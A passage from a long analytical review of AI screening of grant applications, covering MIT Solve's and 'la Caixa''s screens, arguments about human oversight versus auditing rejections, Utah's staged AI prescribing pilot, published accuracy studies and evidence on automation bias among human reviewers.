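The tool was worse at giving reasons. When both the tool and staff failed an application, staff found at least one of the tool's stated reasons wrong 53% of the time. The most common errors concerned how the applicant used technology and how well the idea fitted the challenge. The errors about fit raise doubts about the division of labour that Wagh and Hanna recommend, in which AI checks objective matters, including whether a proposal matches the funder's focus, and people judge impact and innovation. Fit may be less objective than it sounds. Staff judged 63% of the tool's longer written explanations good enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided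 not to send any yet.

"la Caixa" has a similar difficulty. To explain a flag, its engineers run the models on each section of a proposal separately, and then on the whole text with one section removed. One proposal's score went up when they took out the part on ethical and social issues. The applicant could learn from this that the section lowered her score, but not what was wrong with it.

### Checking rejections or checking the middle

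Of the two systems, only MIT Solve's can reject a proposal without a person reading it. If an odd proposal gets a very low score there, the tool fails it, and no one reads it unless it is audited. At "la Caixa", two experienced people read such a proposal, and the models can send proposals forward by themselves but cannot reject them.

MIT Solve assumes that a low probability means a weak application. The "la Caixa" trial gives some reason for caution, because all three of its models put a project that later won funding in the bottom class. A model can be most confident about the kind of project it has rarely seen, and people who check only the applications it is unsure about would miss such a project. "la Caixa" relies on readers to notice these projects, but in the trial they did not. Extra readers help only if they can recognise good projects that the models rate poorly. People who have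 sat on a programme's past committees know what it usually funds, but they may favour the same kinds of proposal as the models.

The better arrangement also depends on how much time a quick reading takes compared with the time it saves. In 2025, "la Caixa" needed about three short readings for every proposal it removed, and each removal spared three experts a full review. At MIT Solve, the quick reading is most of the work the tool was meant to save. If two staff members had to confirm every Fail, each failed application would take more staff time than it did before the tool existed.

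The arrangements also scale differently. If "la Caixa" wanted its screen to remove half of all applications, people would have to read more than half of them, because they reinstate over a third of those the models flag. MIT Solve could double its rejections by moving a cutoff, and staff would have fewer applications to read. That makes its approach more attractive to a funder with very many applications. It also makes it easy to reject too many applications automatically, because the first applicants to lose a human reading would be those whose cases staff had previously thought doubtful enough to read.

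## The view that oversight should test the system rather than each decision

When a funder moves a cutoff, it can change the outcome for hundreds of applicants, and a person reading one case at a time may never notice. Some critics therefore want oversight to concentrate on the larger choices of whether to use a system, where to set its cutoff and when to switch it off. Some of them hold this view because they think reviewers go along with bad systems, and others because they think reviewers interfere with good ones.

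### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from a tool's advice. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, so that officials don't approve everything without reading it.

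Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but that puts the burden on those the decision has already harmed, who may not know they can ask. Judges and child-protection workers already have discretion, and Green cites evidence that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms (see the later section on reviewers' mistakes). None of the seven policies defines "meaningful".

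More broadly, Green argues that promising human review makes a poor system easier to adopt. In one case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

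The promise of human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who review the decisions. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use it. A funder could easily shift blame in the same way. It could give a programme officer an afternoon to confirm 200 AI rejections and then blame her for a serious mistake, although somebody else chose the model, the threshold and the deadline.

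Green would make an agency justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the software has performed in tests on that task. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is reliable, software can make most decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone. In between, people should decide by default, with help from software only where experiments show that it improves their decisions.

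For grants, this would allow a program to automatically reject budgets above a published limit. Judging merit requires far more discretion, so even a reliable model could at most assist the people doing it. Green's doubts about human reviewers therefore do not support AI-only rejections like those in the cybersecurity call.

The agency would also have to test the human part of the system. Green proposes laboratory experiments with ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who would do the job. A funder could give its programme officers a batch of old proposals, including some good ones that the software rejects, and count how many of those the officers rescue. If they rescue hardly any, the funder should not present their review as a safeguard. The trial at "la Caixa" came close to this test, and its readers missed the one flagged proposal that went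 on to win a grant.

Finally, the agency would publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's consent before they use surveillance technology. A research council could adapt this fairly easily. A private foundation has no electorate, so it is less clear who would have the standing to refuse approval.

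### The case for limiting overrides

The other group starts from the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he compared how well trained professionals and simple statistical formulas, given the same information, predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or an applicant would do well at law school. The formulas were often more accurate than the professionals and seldom less accurate.

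*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. The formula did about as well as the better of two prison psychiatrists on each kind of prediction, and neither psychiatrist matched it on both. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons between formulas and professionals. Formulas were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them, and professionals were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also concludes that weighted formulas beat expert intuition at predicting results such as graduate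 students' grades.

Recht argues that formulas beat human judgment almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy. If a share *q* of the proposals that look identical in the recorded data will succeed, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*, the average squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For example, if one in ten succeeds, the average squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.13 for a forecast of 30%. Even an experienced reader with only the same data cannot do better than forecasting the group's true rate.

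A reviewer can improve on a formula if she knows something the data leave out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that anybody who knows about the leg should override the formula, but he wanted to keep count of how often professionals were right when they claimed that a case was special. If they did worse than the formula on those cases, he thought it best to ignore their claims.

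A funder that followed Meehl would let staff override a score because of a fact the system lacked, such as that a file was corrupted, but would be wary of overrides based on a feeling that the proposal deserves better. It could require a written reason and a supervisor's approval, as Green mentions Allegheny County in Pennsylvania does for its child-protection screening tool. It would also record every override and check the results later.

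The readers at "la Caixa" do badly on Meehl's count, since none of the proposals they reinstated early on won a grant. But wrongly reinstating a proposal does far less harm than wrongly rejecting one, so it makes sense to restrict overrides that reject a proposal much more tightly than overrides that reinstate one.

Meehl's evidence also applies less well to grants than to parole. A parole formula predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, which anyone can check, but a screening model usually predicts what a panel will decide. Suppose the model rejects a proposal, but a reader advances it because she thinks panels undervalue its field. If the panel then rejects it, her override counts as an error, even if she was right about the science. Meehl thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht warns that formulas become less accurate as the people they describe change,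 so even an excellent one needs regular testing.

### Auditing the rejections

A silent trial alongside a normal call for proposals, like the one at "la Caixa", can test a system before launch. Once the system is live, experts no longer review the proposals it rejects, but auditing a sample of them recovers some of the lost information.

After the system has scored the proposals in a call, a computer picks a random share of the rejections and adds them to the pile for full review. They are unmarked, so reviewers cannot defer to the system or react against it. The funder treats them like any other proposals and pays for any that win. Staff wait until after this to look up which ones the system had rejected, and then count how many succeeded. The sample has to come from all the rejections, because staff can learn little about the system's most confident decisions from proposals just below the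 threshold.

If staff check *n* randomly chosen rejections and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all rejections is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 5% for 60 rejections and 1% for 300. This is because, if a share *p* of all rejections is wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If staff do find mistakes, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

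| Wrongful rejections found | Cases needed to put the error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |

For a large funder, auditing a sample of rejections uses only a small share of the reviews that screening saves. If UKRI screened out a quarter of its applications, about 4,770 a year, auditing 300 of them would take 900 reviews, or 6% of the reviews saved. Even if the audit found no wrongful rejections, there could still be nearly 48 among the 4,770.

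In a small call, an audit has to cover a large share of the rejections. With only 500 rejections, a funder would have to audit about 225, nearly half, to be 95% confident that fewer than five were wrong. "la Caixa" left out 76 proposals in 2025, so it would need about four years to accumulate 300 rejections, and because it retrains its models every year, those rejections would come from different versions. Pooling several calls provides more rejections to sample but can hide a failure in one field. A screen that works well for chemistry and badly for linguistics may still perform well on average if few linguists apply.

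The funder also has to decide what counts as a success. Most good proposals go unfunded, so counting only awards will make the screen look safer than it is. Counting every proposal that reviewers rated fundable shows more of the screen's mistakes. Reviewers disagree, however, so some of the apparent mistakes will be proposals that happened to draw generous reviewers.

Audits need to continue as long as the system runs, because applicants and their writing tools change. The audits also provide expert scores for retraining, which "la Caixa" lacks for the proposals it leaves out.

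Testing the system protects no one unless the funder is willing to suspend it. The funder should decide before seeing the results how many errors would trigger a suspension, perhaps three fundable proposals among 300 rejected ones, since staff who rely on a screen may be tempted to explain bad results away. It also has to keep enough reviewers available to take over, because a funder that has let its pool of experts shrink may be unable to switch the system off.

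### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

A funder can move from full human review to audits in stages. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne.

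ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which human review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool in such a pilot ordinarily advances to the next stage only if it reaches a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. The state audits the companies' figures and can end a pilot at any time. Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason.

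By the same arithmetic, 100 patients without a serious error would put the rate of serious errors below 3%, and 600 would put it below 0.5%. Nolla has reported a different measure, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. That figure is less reassuring if the remaining disagreements were about missed skin cancers rather than the choice of cream. The physicians in the first stage also see the AI's prescription before they judge it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a blind audit would be.

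An earlier Utah pilot initially set its threshold for relaxing review too loosely. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for high blood pressure and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the company's physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. They would then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At first the agreement counted the 250 renewals across all drugs, so the AI could have qualified to renew antidepressants without advance review because of a good record on blood-pressure pills. The state now requires 250 for each group of medicines.

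This has slowed progress. Between January and September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to figures relayed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Critics still think the state is moving too fast. By July the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous", which is what the stages are meant to achieve. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that pharmacists can also ask for one.

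A research funder could begin with a silent trial, then have people confirm every rejection, and later rely on audits. "la Caixa" has taken only the first two steps. Relying on audits is riskier for a funder than for a clinic, because wrongly rejecting a project usually has no visible result. A clinic that checked few cases might still hear from patients whose acne got worse, but a funder would depend almost entirely on its audits to find mistakes.

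### The applicant outside the sample

One objection is that an audit does little for the person wrongly rejected. If UKRI audited 300 of 4,770 rejections, an ecologist whose worthy proposal had been rejected would have a 6% chance of a full review. If her proposal wasn't audited, she would lose her chance of a grant, and the funder could still truthfully report an error rate below 1%. Recht, who accepts much of Meehl's reasoning, points out that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

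Defenders of audits reply that having a person read every case might not have helped the rejected applicant either. If the reader would have accepted the machine's decision, the review would only have appeared to protect her. An audit can also lead the funder to correct a threshold that is rejecting many people like her, which a reader who sees only a few cases is unlikely to do.

The reply is stronger if the funder finishes the audit before it awards the money. If the sample turned up too many mistakes, the funder could then send all the other rejected proposals to reviewers, including the ecologist's. An audit that ends after the awards helps only later applicants, and the ecologist would have to rely on an appeal, if the funder allows one.

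The reply is weaker if the same kind of applicant loses every year. Someone whose field the model consistently marks down gains nothing from its accuracy in other fields. The funder can audit extra cases from fields it is worried about, but to show that the error rate in each field is below 1%, it would need to check about 300 cases from each without finding an error.

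## How accurate automated screening is and which errors matter most

A funder can look at published tests before running its own trial or audit. There are only a handful, and nearly all measure how closely software reproduces people's decisions about old proposals. The software does fairly well at checking paperwork and much less well at judging merit.

### From checking invoices to finding flaws

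*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two Portuguese programmes whose reviewers work with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. One programme reimburses households for improvements such as new windows and solar panels, and it received about 80,000 claims with an average of eleven documents each. The model compares the invoices with the applicant's form and flags any amount or name that doesn't match for a reviewer. On 200 test samples, 88% of its outputs were accurate, and reviewers could skip about three quarters of the checks. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after reviewers began using the tool, though other changes may have contributed.

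The second programme helps companies expand abroad. The model judged which of a company's planned activities were valid, and whether each was marketing or organisational. On 764 past applications, it agreed with reviewers only about 70% of the time, and more often with the applicants' own labels. Applicants have an interest in how a funder classifies their spending, so a model that tends to agree with them is a poor check on their labels.

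Marques and colleagues also report that the similarity between the model's summaries and the reviewers' rose from 0.77 to 0.99 once reviewers had the tool, which they interpret as better alignment. Only the first figure is evidence of accuracy, because a reviewer who starts from the model's summary will probably finish with something close to it.

*Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* reports a smaller American test in which a model's early checks of things like word count and timeline matched a human's on 23 of 27 proposals. Ordinary software counts words without error, so a funder hardly needs a language model for that.

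Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested whether a model notices flaws in a proposal. They damaged six real engineering and physical sciences proposals in 42 ways, for instance by inflating the budget, removing a key team member or shortening the timetable. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, then reviewed the damaged versions and criticised the planted flaw about 21% of the time.

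The model caught 41% of mismatches between a proposal and the call, its best result, although the researchers created those by editing the call document. It caught only 6% of the flaws in clarity and never noticed when an acronym's definition was missing. Thorne and colleagues suspect that models work out the meaning from context and don't report the problem, whereas a human reader would. Having the model read one section at a time raised detection from 17% to 29%. A "council" of five simulated reviewers with different outlooks did no better than a single reading.

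The scores were also unstable. When the model read the whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between proposals, and the rest was noise from one run to the next. Reading section by section raised the share reflecting real differences to 50%. The researchers didn't give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so the 21% can't be compared with a human rate, though humans would surely have missed some flaws too.

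### Keywords against a language model

The clearest figures on wrongful rejections come from a study in India, *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two screens on 959 proposals to a national programme that preferred policy research to technology research. A screening committee had already chosen 323 of the proposals for expert review. The researchers treated those 323 as the worthy ones, although many presumably never won a grant.

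In the first screen, people listed words that reflected the programme's priorities, and software kept or rejected each proposal based on the words it contained. In the second, a language model decided whether a proposal's objectives fitted a set of themes.

| | Keyword lists | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy proposals kept | 255 | 148 |
| Wrongful rejections | 68 | 175 |
| Wrongful passes | 115 | 96 |
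| Weak proposals rejected | 521 | 540 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| Sorted correctly overall | 80.92% | 71.74% |

The language model screened out more than half of the worthy proposals. A funder that looked only at the last row might think the two screens performed similarly.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, and they gave it little more than the stated objectives. They also added strict rules that rejected any proposal containing certain phrases, which would have removed some worthy proposals regardless of the model's assessment. The keyword lists, by contrast, drew on the knowledge of people who understood the programme's priorities. If those people refined the lists on the same 959 proposals, the lists would do worse on a new call. The committee was also largely sorting by topic, which is where keywords are most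 useful. They would help much less in telling a good policy study from a bad one.

The language model was stricter, passing 244 proposals to the keywords' 370, but this explains only part of the gap in recall. Adding 126 proposals drawn at random from the language model's rejects, to match the keywords' total, would have recovered about 31 more worthy ones. That would have raised its recall to about 55%, still well short of the keywords' 79%.

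Which screen is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful pass has a weight of 1 and a wrongful rejection has a weight of *c*, the weighted total of errors is 115 + 68*c* for the keyword screen and 96 + 175*c* for the language model. The two totals are equal when *c* is about 0.18. The language model is therefore preferable only if losing a worthy proposal is less than a fifth as bad as sending reviewers a weak one, a view that funders are unlikely to hold.

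### When no screen is better

Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that *c* should be high, because experts can correct a wrongful pass but nobody corrects a wrongful rejection. If *c* is high enough, though, the funder should not use either screen. Sending all 959 proposals to the experts would produce 636 wrongful passes and no wrongful rejections, for a weighted error total of 636. The keyword screen has a lower total only if *c* is below 7.7, and the language model only if *c* is below 3.1. These limits are the number of weak proposals each screen removed for every worthy one it lost. A funder that considers one lost proposal as bad as ten wasted reviews should therefore use neither screen.

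By the same measure, the trial at "la Caixa" removed 85 proposals for every eventual winner it lost. That figure counts only grant winners as worthy, a far more lenient standard than the Indian committee's. "la Caixa" also screened out only around one in six applications, according to Science|Business, while the Indian screens removed 61% and 75%.

The value of *c* also depends on whose loss counts. A wrongly rejected applicant loses her whole chance of a grant. A funder with a fixed budget gives the money to another project, so it loses only the difference in value between the two. If a fifth of worthy proposals would win $500,000 each, and the replacement is worth 5% less, a wrongful rejection costs the funder $5,000 on average.

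Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, value an hour of a reviewer's time at about $55. If three reviewers each spend an hour on a weak proposal, a wrongful pass costs about $165 and *c* is about 30, which is far too high for either Indian screen to be worth using. If they each spend a full day, *c* falls to about 4 and the keyword screen becomes worth using.

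Wages probably understate the cost of reviews, because willing reviewers are scarce. Sandström and Thelwall report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) that people decline about nine in ten of UKRI's review requests. At that rate, a funder has to send about 30 requests to get three reviews. Reasonable funders could therefore choose quite different values of *c*, but each should at least choose one before setting a threshold.

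### Ranking proposals on merit

The software had a harder task in the September 2026 study of 2,267 British applications than in the Indian one, because these were open calls with no set topic and the models had to rank proposals on quality. Thelwall and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. The largest Gemma did best. Averaging ten runs instead of five raised its agreement with the reviewers' average scores slightly, from 0.24 to 0.26.

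The average of several reviewers' scores is less erratic than any one reviewer's scores, so it is easier to agree with. A fair comparison between the model and a human reviewer measures each one's agreement with another individual reviewer.

| Average agreement (1 = same order, 0 = no relation) | With a reviewer | With a panel member |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

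The model performs nearly as well as a reviewer but much worse than a panel member. The comparison with panel members is partly unfair, because they have all seen the same reviews before they score. The model also had only two sections of each proposal, with nothing on the team or the budget.

Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as a comparison between two randomly chosen proposals. The proposal that the model scores higher would also have the higher average reviewer score between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

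Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any model can do on a test like this. Suppose each reviewer's score is a shared view of the proposal plus random noise, and two reviewers correlate at *r*. Even a flawless judge would then correlate with the average of three reviewers at only √(3*r*/(1 + 2*r*)), which is about 0.70 when *r* = 0.24. On the same assumptions, a fourth reviewer would reach about 0.34, a bit better than the model's 0.26 but still far below 0.70.

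A correlation of 0.26 is still of some use for screening. Suppose a funder rejects the quarter of proposals that the model ranks lowest, and counts the fifth with the best average reviews as worthy. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the screen rejects about 14% of the worthy proposals, compared with 25% for a lottery. In a call with 1,000 applications, that means rejecting about 28 of the best 200. Some of those 28 would have been in the top fifth only because their reviewers were generous, but the funder could not tell which ones.

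Human agreement varies widely between funders. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Svege analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, averaging between 0.50 and 0.65 on a measure of how far scores reflect the application rather than the reviewer. The same model would probably match reviewers' scores better there than in Britain, because the Norwegian scores are more consistent. Stable habits, such as one reviewer always being harsh, explained only 3.1% of the disagreement. About 24% depended on the application, and most of the rest had no identifiable source. Replacing or retraining harsh reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement, and Svege expects only small gains from clearer criteria.

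Sandström and Thelwall ran a similar test on 142 applications for medical fellowships from 1994, which they could obtain with the experts' scores because Swedish law gives the public access to official records. They scanned the applications, translated the Swedish ones into English and had six models score each one five times. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average. Where two panels had scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but there were only 26 such cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

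The best result, 0.33, came from the largest Gemma when it read only the title and summary. With the full text it scored 0.24. The sample is too small to show that the extra text made the results worse, but it evidently helped little. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns and not evaluating anything. Because the largest Gemma ranked proposals about as well without the methods, it is very unlikely to have been judging them when it had the full text. The models also agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the experts, so they share some tendencies that the experts don't. That may weaken a safeguard like the one at "la Caixa", which flags a proposal only when all its models agree.

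The highest agreement comes from a more specialised setting, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where scientists apply for time on instruments that fire neutrons at materials. Ding and colleagues at the laboratory had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of two-page proposals in a round and pick the stronger of each. A round of 50 proposals requires 1,225 comparisons, which no human panel would attempt but which cost less than $6 with the model, at about half a cent each.

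The researchers then gave each proposal a strength *s*, chosen so that the chance of proposal *i* beating proposal *j* is as close as possible to *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The correlation between the resulting order and the human ranking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the round, and was typically about 0.6. These figures are a little too high, because the researchers broke ties in each ranking by looking at the other. Still, comparing pairs may well suit models better than giving scores, which tend to bunch together near the top of the scale, though nobody has tried it on the British applications.

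### What newer models might change

All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and those in the British and Swedish studies were small or medium-sized even for their time, so these results are a poor guide to what a current frontier model could do with a full proposal.

The British study is the main result published so far from a project at the Open University, Sheffield and Salford, which UKRI funded with about £200,000. According to The Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, the team planned to test AI for picking out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality. It hoped to have a blueprint for funders by October 2026. The project also aims to simulate AI in the review process and study the effects on equality, according to the University of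 Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

Some of that work will continue under new grants. One project will simulate how AI shortlisting would change rankings and reviewers' workload. A larger project, due to start in December 2026 with "la Caixa" among its partners, will test whether people can manipulate AI reviewers (The Open University, *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience*).

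In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested two frontier models from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, as reviewers of research plans. For each of eight research projects, a researcher in the field wrote a one-page plan, and three older AI systems each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and the two frontier models then scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

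The human reviewers gave the human-written plans 3.52 out of 5 on average and the AI-written ones 3.51. Both frontier models scored the AI-written plans about one point higher than the human-written ones. They also correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written the plan all 32 times, while the human reviewers were right roughly three times in four.

The scoring guide may explain part of this, because it rewarded named tools, timelines and plans for risk, which AI-written plans tend to include as boilerplate. But the human reviewers used the same guide and showed no such preference. The test used eight projects and one-page plans, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the results cannot show whether the models would pick better research. Still, a one-point penalty for writing one's own proposal could easily push it below a threshold. A funder could check for this before launch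 by having its model score human and AI versions of the same proposals.

Many applicants already write with AI. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of proposals to American agencies, which found that proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to work the agencies had recently funded. A screen trained on past awards might score such proposals higher for their content, and a language model might score them higher for their style. Applicants who know what kind of screener they face can also tailor their proposals to it.

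### Why past decisions are a weak standard

Even a screen that matched past decisions perfectly could be bad. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold used the Swedish applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that reproduced those scores exactly would reproduce that gap. A low correlation with the scores is also hard to interpret, since the model may have failed to detect real merit, failed to reproduce the reviewers' prejudice, or both.

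Past panels may also have favoured projects that were ready to start, the habit that worries Trattner and LaRosa. If they did, a screen that rejects a less ready project will usually count as correct, because the panel would have rejected it too.

Research outcomes would be a better basis for judging a screen, but rejected projects usually have no results to judge. When Ding and colleagues compared their rankings with later publications, they could use only accepted proposals, because rejected teams never got to do their experiments. Their measure was Σ(1 − *R*ᵢ)*N*ᵢ / Σ*N*ᵢ, where *N* is the number of publications from a proposal and *R* is its rank, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. A ranking that put all the productive proposals near the top would score close to 1, and one unrelated to publications would score about 0.5.

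On one instrument the model scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47, and on another the model scored 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51. Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that the model is no worse than people at spotting proposals that will lead to publications, but on these figures neither was noticeably better than chance. The accepted proposals had already passed human review, so they may have been too alike for anyone to separate. The data cannot show whether either ranking could distinguish accepted proposals from rejected ones, which is the question that matters for screening.

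Outcomes can mislead even when they are available. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a sound idea for a vaccine that researchers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects. The decision to fund it would look like a mistake if judged by its results. A funder also cannot simply compare what funded and rejected researchers later achieved, because the grant itself helps people achieve more.

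One partial remedy is to look for rejected ideas that succeeded anyway. UKRI is paying for a system that links funding records to later research and identifies what its developers call "phoenixes", ideas that were denied funding but thrived elsewhere. Each phoenix is a possible wrongful rejection, and a funder could check how its screen would have scored the original proposal. But this method finds only ideas that somebody else paid for or that needed little money. An audit sample can also include ideas that were never pursued, because reviewers assess the rejected proposals themselves. Even then, the funder learns how the research turned out only for the few proposals it then decides to fund.

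## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

A screen that wrongly rejects a fifth of the worthy proposals may still do little harm if human reviewers find those proposals and put them back. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, makes reviewers less likely to catch these errors. People also make the opposite mistake and overrule correct recommendations. Researchers have found both problems in real organisations.

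### The MIT Solve experiment

The closest evidence for grant-making comes from a spring 2024 experiment with MIT Solve, the competition for social entrepreneurs that now uses software to pass and fail many applications by itself. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 of the 531 applications to a health equity challenge. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates.

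OpenAI's GPT-4 had already recommended passing or failing each application on five criteria. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, the AI's recommendations alone, or the recommendations with a written rationale. The screeners always had the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
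|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended a pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended a fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The AI recommended passing only 42% of the applications, while the unaided screeners passed 68%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed 47% of the time. The unaided screeners agreed with the AI only slightly more often than that, so most of the later agreement must come from the AI's influence.

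Three of the criteria were factual: whether the applicant had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question and used technology. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. When the AI recommended failing an application on factual grounds, the share of screeners who passed it fell from 41% without AI to 18% with the recommendation alone and 21% with reasons, and the last two figures are too close to tell apart. When the AI's objection was a matter of opinion, the share fell from 76% to 56% with the recommendation alone and to about 44% with reasons. The written reasons therefore persuaded screeners more on matters of opinion, where they had no facts to check the reasons against.

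Experts and students moved towards rejection by similar amounts. This seems to conflict with Wagh and Hanna's report that experienced reviewers used the AI more selectively.

Following the AI was not necessarily a mistake, since MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the applications at this stage and the unaided screeners were passing two thirds. The researchers therefore compared the decisions with outside judges' ratings. Screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better applications than either of the other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without. The newest version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for screeners who saw the recommendation without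 written reasons. Adding written reasons did not improve decisions beyond the recommendation alone in any of the three versions.

In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports how often screeners overrode the AI when it mistakenly recommended rejecting an application that the judges rated highly. Screeners did so 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time when they also saw reasons.

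Suppose an AI screen rejects 50 proposals, four of them worthy, and the readers who check the rejections behave like these screeners. Readers who see the rejections without the AI's reasons would send about 20 proposals on to full review, including three of the four worthy ones. Readers who also see the reasons would send on 17 or 18, including one or two of the worthy ones. Experts would then have two or three fewer proposals to review, but readers would miss about half of the worthy ones they would have caught without the reasons.

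The gap between 80% and 40% may be smaller in another call for proposals. The AI recommended failing only 28 applications, and the judges rated only some of those highly, so both percentages depend on a few applications. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the written reasons led screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals, which funders most want human readers to save.

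### Child-protection workers and wrong scores

Child-protection agencies use similar software to decide which reports of abuse to investigate, and researchers have studied their staff at work for years. In 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses a family's past records to score each report from 1 to 20 based on how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. Hotline staff see the score and decide whether to send an investigator. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

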